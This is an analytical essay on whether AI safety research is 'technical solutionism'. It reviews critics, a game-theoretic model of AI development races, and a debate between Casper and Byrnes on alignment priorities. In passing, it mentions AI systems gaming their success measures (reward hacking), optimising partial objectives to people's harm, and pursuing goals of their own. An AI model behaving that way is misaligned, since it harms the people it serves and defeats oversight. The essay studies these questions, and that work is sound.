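# Strong and weak versions of the charge that AI safety is technical solutionism

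## What technical solutionism means and the four claims it can make about AI safety

Technical solutionism means treating a problem as one that technology can solve when the best remedy may be partly or wholly non-technical. Critics often bring this charge against people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. They argue that researchers treat AI risk as an engineering question when it is largely a question of who owns AI systems, who profits from them and who can stop them. This charge combines several accusations. Some concern what researchers believe and others concern how they spend their time, so evidence that settles one can be irrelevant to another.

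A country can reduce road deaths by improving its cars, with better brakes or frames that absorb a crash, or by changing what drivers and manufacturers do, with speed limits, police patrols and lawsuits. AI has the same two kinds of lever. A technical lever reduces risk by changing or examining the AI systems themselves, through training methods, testing or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). An institutional lever reduces risk by changing what people and organisations do, through law, liability, treaties or public oversight.

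### From the technological fix to solutionism

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965 and meant it as a recommendation, according to Johnston (2018) in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that getting large numbers of people to behave differently was harder than setting up the Manhattan Project once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. A technological fix either removes a social problem without anyone having to change their attitudes, or alters the problem enough to make it easier to solve. One of Weinberg's examples came from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who had observed that a safer car would cut traffic deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than a campaign to teach careful driving.

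Other examples have aged worse. After the Watts riots in Los Angeles in August 1965, Weinberg wrote to officials proposing air conditioners for slum dwellings, on the theory that riots come with hot weather. He put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 homes. But the letters Johnston quotes show that he wanted the cooling to keep the peace only until deeper social changes could take effect. He could be bolder in private, and once asked a colleague whether technology might make social science obsolete, but in print he conceded most of his critics' points. He wrote that fixes tend to be incomplete, that they often replace one social problem with another, and that someone has to take social action to put them into effect. Technology would "never replace social engineering", but it would widen the options and buy time.

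The word "solutionism" got its present meaning from Evgeny Morozov's 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. In an excerpt published in the magazine Policy Options, Morozov describes solutionists as people who recast complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers. He says his criticism goes beyond the old point that everything looks like a nail to someone with a hammer. He objects to how solutionists define the problem, and he thinks some of what they try to fix, such as inefficiency and ambiguity in politics, is useful. Weinberg had noticed something similar but didn't mind it. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available to end it.

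Siffels and Sharon (2024), in *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, call Morozov's idea the "thick" conception of solutionism and complain that most writers use a "thin" one that amounts to Weinberg's fix. Their case is the Dutch contact-tracing app, the Coronamelder. The government announced the app in April 2020 to relieve municipal health workers, who could not keep up with tracing the contacts of infected people by hand. By the time the government released it that autumn, officials were saying its purpose was to trace contacts faster and find ones that manual tracers missed. The government had kept the plan for an app but changed the problem it was meant to solve, and nobody was using it to relieve the health workers. Siffels and Sharon call the problem left behind an "orphan problem". A similar case would be a ministry that set out to reduce road deaths, found that it was good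 at building strong cars, and ended up counting only the deaths of people inside them, leaving pedestrian deaths as the orphan problem.

"Techno-fix" and "techno-solutionism" have become insults, so they are of little use in deciding anything. Sætra and Selinger (2024) offer neutral definitions in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*. A techno-fix is a technological remedy that leaves social norms alone and needs little political power or economic incentive. Techno-solutionism is a wider outlook, optimistic about the revolutionary potential of science and engineering and usually willing to change norms. A critic who uses either term in this sense still has to show that the remedy is bad. The definition of techno-solutionism also fits a good deal of AI safety poorly, since a researcher who expects AI to end in disaster is not optimistic about technology. The sense that matters for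 the charge is narrower and doesn't require optimism, because a person can be pessimistic about engineering solutions and still consider no other kind.

### The five traps

That narrower sense comes closest to the one in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). They were writing about computer scientists, including themselves, who try to build fair machine-learning systems, not about AI safety. Researchers fall into what they call the solutionism trap when they fail to see that the best answer to a problem may not involve technology.

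Selbst and colleagues' running example is software that scores criminal defendants before trial, often for the risk that they will not turn up in court. A designer who starts from the score can keep improving it, and keep taking in more of the courtroom around it, without ever asking whether to build it. Selbst and colleagues would ask that first, because a policy of releasing defendants in non-violent cases might make the score unnecessary. They identify two situations in which starting from technology goes wrong. In one, people still disagree about what the goal means, and the software commits everyone to one answer. In the other, the setting is too complicated to model, and an approximation is as likely to do harm as good. They accept that a designer may consider all this and rightly decide to build.

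The other four traps concern what happens when designers leave society out of the model:

- The framing trap: failing to model the whole system in which fairness has to hold, including, say, the judge who ignores the score.
- The portability trap: moving a tool from the social setting it suits to one where it misleads or does harm.
- The formalism trap: expecting a mathematical definition to capture a contested idea such as fairness.
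- The ripple effect trap: overlooking how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people who were there before it.

Selbst and colleagues propose a sociotechnical approach as the remedy, which means studying a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it.

Their argument needs some adjusting before it applies to AI safety. A court can stop using its scoring software and carry on as before. AI safety researchers, like car engineers, deal with a danger that the technology itself creates, so a technical remedy is much less far-fetched than air conditioning was for Watts. But someone who asks only how to make a powerful AI system safe still falls into the solutionism trap, because they have skipped the question of whether anyone should build it yet.

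### Alignment and AI safety

Alignment, one part of AI safety, means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. An aligned system can still cause harm if people use it badly, just as a car with perfect steering can still crash if its driver is drunk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, privacy, the concentration of power and AI governance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is similarly broad, with sections on assessing downstream impacts and building trustworthy systems. However, Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that researchers who would accept the broad definition often talk and act according to a narrower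 one, in which AI safety deals with catastrophes from future systems or is a branch of safety engineering. The charge can therefore be absurd or plausible depending on which definition a critic has in mind, since the broad one covers some researchers who study only law.

"Alignment" also has several meanings, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals it can refer to. Task reliability means that the system does what its developers want. Social judiciousness means that the system does not create or worsen undesirable social trends in the setting where people use it. Takeover avoidance means that a very capable future system does not pursue ends that threaten human control. In the second sense, a recommender system can do exactly what its designers wish and still be misaligned, because the system has to be aligned together with its social surroundings. The claim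 that alignment would be enough is very different in each sense. In the second, it is close to a truism and hardly solutionist. The definition of alignment given above is nearest to the first.

### Who the charge may be aimed at

Critics who speak of "AI safety people" may mean any of three groups, and it takes evidence to determine which of them the charge fits.

Laboratory safety teams work at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, and try to make their employer's models safer. They mostly use technical tools in their daily work, and their employer also sells the models.

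Independent theorists work outside the companies on the conceptual foundations of alignment. Their concerns are similar to those of researchers who study highly advanced future systems. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in that research around 2016.

Effective-altruist governance researchers are policy researchers or funders whose work on AI grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. Their work is about how institutions can shape AI, so a critic who calls them solutionists must be accusing them of something subtler than neglecting politics.

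### The four claims

| Claim | What it asserts | The same claim about car engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial | Alignment researchers deny that AI risk has social and political dimensions. | They deny that speeding, drink and policing have anything to do with road deaths. |
| Sufficiency | They believe that solving alignment would by itself make AI safe. | They believe that a good enough car would end road deaths under any traffic law. |
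| Priority | They give technical levers more effort than the risks justify. | They pour money into airbags when the same money would save more lives through speed limits. |
| Sequencing | They treat institutions as downstream of technical success: a way to buy time for it, or something it will later repair. | They support speed limits until the safe car arrives, or leave traffic law for the safe car to sort out. |

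Denial is the easiest claim to test because it is about what people say. Sincere statements by alignment researchers that politics shapes AI risk would refute it. One such statement is enough if the claim covers every researcher, but if it covers researchers in general, the statements have to come from a representative sample or from texts that the field treats as central. Silence about politics is only weak evidence of denial, because a paper can leave politics out without denying that it shapes AI risk.

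Showing that a researcher doesn't believe solving alignment is sufficient for safety takes stronger evidence. A researcher who says that politics matters may mean only that politics will decide whether anyone solves alignment in time. A researcher rejects the sufficiency claim by naming a serious danger that would remain after alignment was solved, such as a government using an obedient system to crush its opponents. Someone can also hold the sufficiency belief without noticing, because they have come to use "safe" to mean "aligned" and so find it true by definition. This is the thick kind of solutionism that Siffels and Sharon describe.

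Testing the priority claim requires figures on where people and money go and a judgement about what technical and institutional work achieve, so statements of belief cannot refute it. Effort is well divided when an extra hour on either kind of work would reduce risk by the same amount. That division need not be even. A field could be right to spend nine-tenths of its hours on technical work if institutional work did little to reduce risk or if plenty of other people were already doing it. Evidence that an extra hour of technical work still reduces risk at least as much as an extra hour on law would refute the claim. The answer also depends on whose effort is being judged. A car engineer who knows nothing about legislation may do the most good by continuing to work on cars, even in a country that badly needs speed limits.

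Morozov has made something close to the priority claim in his own field. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, a 2013 interview with the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, he objects to apps that regulate users when they come at the expense of laws that regulate industries. He also worries that easy fixes drain support from harder reforms. If that happens, technical work does harm beyond taking up hours, and counting papers or salaries won't capture it. The interview also contains a warning for critics. Schüll, who had spent time with people who track their own sleep and diet, told Morozov that they were far more reflective than he had made them out to be. He granted that it might be unfair to judge them by their manifestos.

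The sequencing claim can be tested by asking researchers what role institutions would have after alignment was solved. A plan that gives courts, regulators or voters a permanent role would count against the claim, as would one that lets them decide whether a company may build a system at all. Support for regulation is weaker evidence against it, because the regulation may be a stopgap.

### How the claims relate

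Denial comes close to implying sufficiency. If AI risk had no political side, only the technical problem would be left, and fully solving it would make AI safe. (This assumes that alignment is the whole technical problem, which is doubtful.) Sufficiency does not imply denial, since a person can think that politics will decide whether the solution arrives and still think that the solution would be enough. Evidence against sufficiency therefore tends to count against denial as well. Evidence against denial, such as quotations about the importance of politics, is less useful to a defender of the field because it leaves sufficiency open.

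Sufficiency also tends to lead to sequencing. If alignment alone would make AI safe, institutions only need to support work on alignment. But someone can reject sufficiency and still accept sequencing, by granting that an aligned AI would leave dangerous concentrations of power in place and trusting it to help remove them later.

Someone can hold almost any set of beliefs and still have misplaced priorities. Suppose an engineer readily says that no car will protect a driver who hits a wall at twice the speed limit, and then spends a whole road-safety budget on airbags. She has rejected the claim that technical fixes are sufficient, but she may still have wasted much of the money.

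A campaigner for an AI treaty can make a different mistake. Suppose she wants governments to halt the training of stronger systems until researchers have solved alignment. She does not deny the politics, and she does not put too much effort into technical work, since she spends all her working hours on the treaty. Yet the treaty would lapse once alignment was solved, and she may have no view on who should control the system that follows. That is a mistake if institutions will still be needed then, just as a speed limit outside a school will still be needed when cars are better. If institutions are needed only until alignment is solved, a temporary treaty is sensible.

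Refuting the denial claim does not refute the priority or sequencing claims, as Weinberg's case shows. He accepted that technology would never replace social engineering and called his own fixes incomplete, so he made neither the denial claim nor the sufficiency claim. He is more open to criticism on priority. He urged the government to turn its laboratories on social problems partly because it already had laboratories, which is a reason to use them but not evidence that the problems need them. His sequence was the reverse of the one critics attribute to AI safety. Weinberg expected technology to provide time for society to make the lasting change, whereas the treaty campaigner's plan relies on law to provide time for engineers to finish the work.

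## The strong charge: that alignment researchers deny the politics of AI risk

Five critiques from 2023 to 2025 directly attack the technical outlook of AI safety, but none of them claims outright that alignment researchers deny the politics of AI risk. They mostly argue that technical work is not enough to make AI safe. That argument does not show what researchers themselves believe.

### What the critics say

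Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson is a former acting director of the White House science office. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in the journal Science, Lazar and Nelson (2023) call the field's prevailing technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions" and say that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI. They add that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Their argument is closest to the priority claim. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summed the piece up as a call for more sociotechnical work. He co-organised a workshop at Stanford that November, and Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report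 that he wanted deep technical work combined with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

In The Conversation in July 2023, Aaron Snoswell criticized OpenAI's "superalignment" plan to build an AI about as capable as a human researcher and have it help align much smarter systems. He thinks alignment is insufficient because a superintelligent AI could meet a goal such as not causing human extinction and still do immense harm. He also objects that "treating AI alignment as a technical problem puts power in the wrong place", because technologists would then decide which risks and values count. This objection is about legitimacy, so it would stand even if the technical plan worked. Snoswell grants that alignment research may be useful, but he wants society to deal with existing harms first, which is a claim about priorities.

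In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Jessica Dai, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, looks at what AI companies do under the name of alignment. People compare pairs of chatbot answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company uses its predictions to adjust the chatbot. Dai compares this to a focus group and says that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise". She thinks that "focusing at the scale of technical decisions elides these higher-level questions", such as whether to hand important decisions to algorithms at all. This is the priority claim, with the added explanation that companies put effort where the revenue is. Dai also says that many people who worry about extinction share her concerns about the companies, which would be unlikely if they denied the politics.

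Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology wrote *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) in response to the first full International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts published in January 2025. He comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in whole organisations as well as in their machines. He says that the report's contributors mistake a model's reliability for safety. His charge is closest to the sufficiency claim, since people who make that mistake will expect a good enough model to be safe anywhere. But he acknowledges that the report also calls for system-safety methods and discusses how competition pushes companies to neglect risk.

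The last critique is *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by Yulu Pi of the University of Warwick on the preprint platform Qeios. Pi writes that the field "must remain vigilant against the solutionism trap" and sees three symptoms: researchers treat artificial general intelligence (AI that surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks) as inevitable, neglect power, and leave decisions to closed circles of experts. A warning to be vigilant is much weaker than an accusation of denial, and most of it concerns priorities. One of Pi's examples is Dan Hendrycks, a leading safety researcher who helped draft a California bill on frontier models while running a company that evaluated them. Pi objects to the conflict of interest, but the example would also make denial hard to believe, because someone who drafts a bill plainly thinks that law matters.

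### How omission comes to look like denial

Researchers can omit politics from a piece of work without denying it, that is, without believing that it makes no difference. The critics use verbs such as "elide", "neglect" and "ignore", which can describe either omission or denial. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a reading list that includes Lazar and Nelson's piece, describes a narrow technical approach as one that "ignores" the social setting of AI. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) comes closer to alleging denial, but it still criticizes an omission when it complains that industry researchers market alignment as benefiting humanity "without acknowledging the vast diversity of the human experience".

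Selective quotation can have the same effect. Dai quotes Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, as saying of alignment "that's a technical problem". The quotation comes from a New York Times interview, *What if A.I. Sentience Is a Question of Degree?* (2023), in which the interviewer asked for the most pressing issues and Bostrom named alignment first. His next sentence after the quoted words was "Then there is the problem of governance", and he went on to say that a broadly cooperative approach was maybe the most important thing to him. Dai reports his view of alignment accurately, but a reader who has only her essay could easily think he was calling all of AI risk a technical problem.

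Finally, some readers arrive at the denial reading through two invalid inferences. When a critic argues that technical work is not enough, they infer that the researchers must think it is. But a doctor who says that surgery won't cure a patient without months of physiotherapy has not accused the surgeon of thinking otherwise. These readers then infer that researchers who think technical work is enough must see no politics in AI risk, which doesn't follow either.

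### The best case for the charge

The case for denial is better if it starts from the texts that define the field's problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned philosophers' worries about advanced AI into five research problems:

- Negative side effects: a system does damage on the way to its goal.
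- Reward hacking: it games the measure of its success.
- Scalable oversight: people have to supervise it on tasks that they cannot check closely.
- Safe exploration: it has to try new actions without doing something disastrous.
- Distributional shift: it meets conditions unlike those of its training.

No company, regulator or voter appears in any of the problems on this list. A student who learned the field from it could work for years without meeting a problem that legislation would solve.

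Definitions can narrow the field further. Dobbe points out that the International AI Safety Report defines a system as one or more models plus components such as an interface or a content filter, with no people in it, and defines safety largely as avoiding harmful outputs. System safety instead treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules. For example, Dobbe notes that a perfectly reliable facial recognition system can help a malicious government persecute a minority. Dobbe's other example is the weather models used in aviation, which are often wrong but safe to fly with because crews update the forecasts with live measurements and train for sudden changes.

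*Unsafe at any AUC*, a 2026 paper on the lessons of past disasters, extends the complaint to most of the field. (AUC measures how well a classifier performs, and the title echoes Ralph Nader's book on dangerous cars.) The paper argues that AI safety research largely tries to make components more reliable, to demand more of them, or to carry out audits and paperwork that nobody has shown to reduce risk.

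A definition matters more than a gap in a single paper because it determines which remedies count. If safety means the absence of harmful outputs, then banning police use of facial recognition is not a safety measure. Dobbe lists bans, protocols and training requirements among the remedies that a narrow definition of the system excludes. A field could therefore come to act as though politics made no difference even if none of its members believed that, and a critic might reasonably call this denial in practice.

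### What silence can show

The phrase "denial in practice" leads to the wrong remedy. Persuasion is what people need if they deny that institutions matter, but it will not do much for researchers who already think they matter and whose training and jobs lead them to work on models. Those researchers need different jobs or colleagues from other disciplines.

Silence about politics is evidence of denial only to the extent that people who took politics seriously would have spoken up. Suppose that 95 in 100 papers on reward hacking by politically minded researchers leave politics out, and 99 in 100 by researchers who deny the politics of AI risk. A reader who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that an author was a denier would raise it only to 51 per cent after reading a paper that left politics out. Silence is stronger evidence in a document that sets out everything needed to make AI safe.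 If politically minded authors would leave institutions out of such a document one time in ten, and deniers nine times in ten, the same reader would go from 50 per cent to 90.

So the documents to check are those that try to cover the whole problem. Bostrom's short answer to the New York Times did, and it included governance. Another is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the announcement that Snoswell criticised. In it, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who were to lead the new team, wrote that managing the risks of superintelligence would require "new institutions for governance" as well as alignment. They also called aligning superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem", which, quoted alone, would make them sound as if they denied the politics of AI risk.

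A company's announcement is weak evidence of what its staff believe. Dai notes that OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation while it publicly asked for more government involvement. But if the announcement was insincere, that doesn't support the denial claim either, because a company that lobbies a legislature knows that politics affects its future.

### The race model

Better evidence comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a theoretical paper written ten years earlier, before there was much of an industry to promote. It models a competition to build the first powerful AI, and was published at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. *Mind the Gap* places Bostrom at the origin of the field, along with one other philosopher, and he and Stuart Armstrong had already written about technical ways of controlling an AI.

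In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is small, the teams are close in skill, and a team can overtake the others by dropping a few precautions.

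Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
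- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster, so it loses *ε*/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at total safety if *μ*/(*en*) is above 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero once *μ* reaches *en*. Because the formula multiplies the number of teams (*n*) by their enmity (*e*), doubling either one has the same effect on the probability of disaster in this case.

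Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
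| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers the risk under all three assumptions. Having fewer teams usually lowers it too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With *μ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities.

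Their remedies are mostly institutional. They suggest building trust between nations and groups ("Friendly teams make friendly AIs"), sharing discoveries, merging teams, and making agreements that let everyone leave a dangerous equilibrium together. They think people can do little about *μ*, which depends on the technology, except steer research towards methods that don't reward risk-taking.

The model is hard to reconcile with the charge of denial. It assumes that any team can achieve total safety by going slower, so disaster comes from competition and not from a lack of technical knowledge. The model is also an answer to Dai's complaint that talk of AI's dangerous capabilities hides several conditions, such as *if we decide* to give AI systems control of resources. In the model, there is no "we" that decides, because each team chooses its best response to the others, and together they can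 arrive at a level of risk that all of them would have made sacrifices to avoid.

Finding out what most alignment researchers think would take surveys, not one paper, but Armstrong and colleagues' model did lead to further work. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on it to study a policy under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extreme profits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that either pause completely or keep racing at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest alone could lead them to a moratorium.

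### Credit from critics

Writers who think AI safety is too technical have noticed this work. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) apply the five traps of Selbst and colleagues to three branches of AI research, including AI safety. They credit AI safety with thinking about whole systems on a longer and wider timescale than usual, and cite the race model as an example. They also see "vigorous discussions" of AI policy coming out of the field. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had already described an emerging consensus on the limits of technical approaches among researchers on both existential risk and fairness.

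Andrus and colleagues still criticise AI safety for looking at society only where human survival is at stake, lacking a sense of history, and considering ripple effects "in a narrowly formal manner". The race model supports the last criticism, since its teams differ in a single number and it leaves out who funds them and what laws they work under. This is a fair complaint about how the field thinks about politics, but it presupposes that the field recognises that politics is involved.

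Formal work can also lead to political conclusions. Valenzuela and Harding report that, at the Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose someone cares about several things, but a machine optimises a measure that includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the machine will eventually make matters arbitrarily bad for that person, because it keeps sacrificing the things left out to increase the things included. Hadfield-Menell then reinterpreted the mathematics so that each feature stood for what a different person cares about. On this reading, anyone the designers leave out misses the benefits and also ends up worse off than before. Some of the audience doubted how well this applies to real systems, since the proof assumes that the features are independent. The result is nonetheless a standard argument for worrying about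 misaligned AI, and Hadfield-Menell used it to argue that more people should have a say in how AI is built.

### The charge restated as sufficiency

A critic can drop the word "denial" and fall back on the sufficiency claim, which is easier to support. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, comes closest to stating it openly. The company calls building safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of our time, and says that it approaches safety and capabilities "as technical problems to be solved through revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs". It presents safety as a feature of its one product, so Dobbe's criticism fits it well. Still, this is a start-up describing its business, and its founders may have views about governance that they didn't include on its home page.

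Other researchers explicitly reject the sufficiency claim. In a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety, says that alignment "isn't good enough". He argues that even if alignment were solved, AI systems that obey their developers would give those developers extreme power. Systems that obey their users may lead to something a little like anarchy, though Krueger allows that norms might adapt if the change is smooth enough.

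Krueger calls another of his arguments the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better aligned one does useful things, so companies have a huge incentive to deploy it while it is still untrustworthy. Partial progress on alignment can therefore increase the risk. (This doesn't count against sufficiency in the strict sense, which is about what happens once alignment is solved.) Krueger also partly agrees with the critics. In Merion West's interview with him, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he says that many of the arguments about superintelligent AI are "framed too much in technical terms". He and Victoria Krakovna, another safety researcher, also co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025).

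The sufficiency claim has clear exceptions as a generalisation about alignment researchers. It is more convincing as a criticism of the field's definitions and models, which can contain the assumption even if nobody would defend it openly. The race model refutes the charge of denial but not the charge of sufficiency, because politics in the model affects whether the first powerful AI is safe, and the game ends once a safe one exists. The variable *e* measures how much a rival's victory disappoints the losing teams, but the model has no payoffs for anyone outside the teams, so it cannot count any harm that the winner does to outsiders with an AI that works as intended.

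## The charge of misplaced priority and the defence that technical work is necessary

The charge of misplaced priority is that a researcher can agree that politics shapes AI risk and that alignment would not be enough, and still be working on the wrong thing. Stephen Casper made roughly that charge against the AI safety community in a March 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, and Steven Byrnes answered him in the comments. Both belong to that community. Casper started out in alignment and interpretability and is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School, which lists him as a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus. Byrnes works on how to align a brain-like kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

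### Casper's two conditions

Casper writes that alignment can be enough for safety only if no catastrophe results from systemic effects and the people in control of AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He considers both conditions highly uncertain. So far, like Krueger, he is rejecting only the claim that alignment is sufficient. But he also finds it puzzling that a community facing these risks concentrates so heavily on alignment. He thinks its core priorities should be building government capacity, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

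A systemic effect is harm that arises from the interaction of many people and systems, without any one of them intending it. Casper's essay gives few examples, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives some. Public bodies that invite comments or applications have always relied on the effort of writing one to limit how many they receive. AI agents could overwhelm such a body with submissions, even if each agent does exactly what its owner asks. Another example is software that sends police to places with a lot of recorded crime. The extra officers record more crime there, the software learns from their records, and it sends still more officers.

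On the second condition, Casper expects powerful AI to spread to many developers, as earlier transformative technologies did. He thinks one coalition is unlikely to monopolise it; no country managed to dominate the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Once many developers have powerful AI, he thinks it almost inevitable that some will be malicious or reckless.

His main analogy is also nuclear. He says "nuclear alignment" is virtually solved, because reactors reliably make energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. The world is still in permanent danger of nuclear war, for institutional reasons. One commenter objected that Casper had left out the danger that alignment research began with, an AI with goals of its own. That is a good reason not to infer from nuclear history that alignment will be easy. But Casper uses the analogy to show what danger would remain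 if engineers succeeded, and a bomb's lack of goals doesn't affect that point.

He also thinks progress on alignment can do harm by speeding up AI development and making misuse worse. He lists alignment algorithms such as training on human preferences, the method Dai compared to a focus group, among the field's investments that have been "doubtfully net-positive for safety at best". Misuse can get worse because a system that reliably does what its operator wants is more useful to an operator who wants something terrible.

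*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) supports the point about misuse by describing how governments and companies already use alignment methods to control information. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer, and about half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers elsewhere use the same kind of training to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb. Ball and Hackemann still consider alignment research necessary. They ask for better auditing, competition between models and more thought from researchers about who else will use their methods.

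Casper gives two explanations for the imbalance he sees. The first is that the community has always consisted overwhelmingly of people with technical training, who know how to solve well-posed technical problems. The second is that AI companies have an interest in describing catastrophic risk as an alignment problem, as they predominantly do. Their proposed solution would have them build the aligned systems, which could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

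Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that there is an imbalance. A field staffed by technical researchers will produce a lot of technical work, and that work may be needed. The explanation from interest also fits some alignment work better than the rest. Byrnes (2025), in *My AGI safety research: 2025 review, '26 plans*, doubts that profit-seeking companies will ever be under immediate economic pressure to do the kind he considers most important. If he and Casper are both right, companies spend heavily on making their products obedient while the research Byrnes cares about gets too little support. The charge that alignment gets too much effort could then be true only of the work on obedience.

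### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes began by denying that people who work on technical alignment generally believe it is sufficient. He said that he often raises the non-technical problems in public, that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does the same, and that practically every alignment researcher he could think of talks about governance and competitive races. He suggested that Casper might have had in mind Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and joked that he would happily expel Amodei from the AI safety community.

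Casper never named anyone who fits the charge, and it isn't easy to find someone who does. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger told a mostly technical audience in 2023 that AI safety is "not purely a technical problem", partly because safety is a common good that nobody has enough incentive to pay for. The charge has become hard to apply even to Amodei, because in 2026 he and the head of Safe Superintelligence signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted the statement in full.

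Byrnes's second point was that alignment is necessary. Without it, he wrote, people will eventually have a recipe for summoning more and more powerful demons that don't care whether humans live or die. More and more people would get hold of the recipe, and running it would be very profitable, much as slave labour is profitable until the slaves revolt. He accepted that humanity could in principle decide never to build such systems, but he was sceptical because "forever is a very long time".

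He then set out what it would take to avoid extinction. Either (A) nobody ever builds superintelligence, or (B) researchers come up with adequate safety practices and (C) the relevant parties follow them. He considers all three very hard. This can be put as a formula. Let *a* be the chance that nobody builds it, *b* the chance that adequate practices exist if somebody does, and *c* the chance that the relevant parties then follow them. The chance of avoiding extinction is

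*a* + (1 − *a*)*bc*

If *b* or *c* is zero, the only hope is never to build the thing, which is Byrnes's point about necessity. But the formula doesn't favour technical work. An extra percentage point on *b* adds (1 − *a*)*c* points to the chance of survival, and an extra point on *c* adds (1 − *a*)*b*. If both stand at 10 per cent, the two are worth the same. If *b* is 90 per cent and *c* is 10 per cent, which is closer to how Casper sees things, a point on *c* is worth nine times as much as a point on *b*. Something can be necessary and still be the wrong place for the next hour of work. (The formula also leaves out systemic effects and deliberate misuse, so it is generous to Byrnes.)

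Byrnes illustrated his view with biosafety laboratories. He complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology still studied potential pandemic viruses at biosafety level 2, which is inadequate for such work and two steps below the strictest level. He didn't think this made inventing level 4 a waste of time. He wants one group to make level-4 technology cheap and easy to use, another to press laboratories to adopt it, a third to argue against studying such viruses at present, and a fourth to stop bioterrorists.

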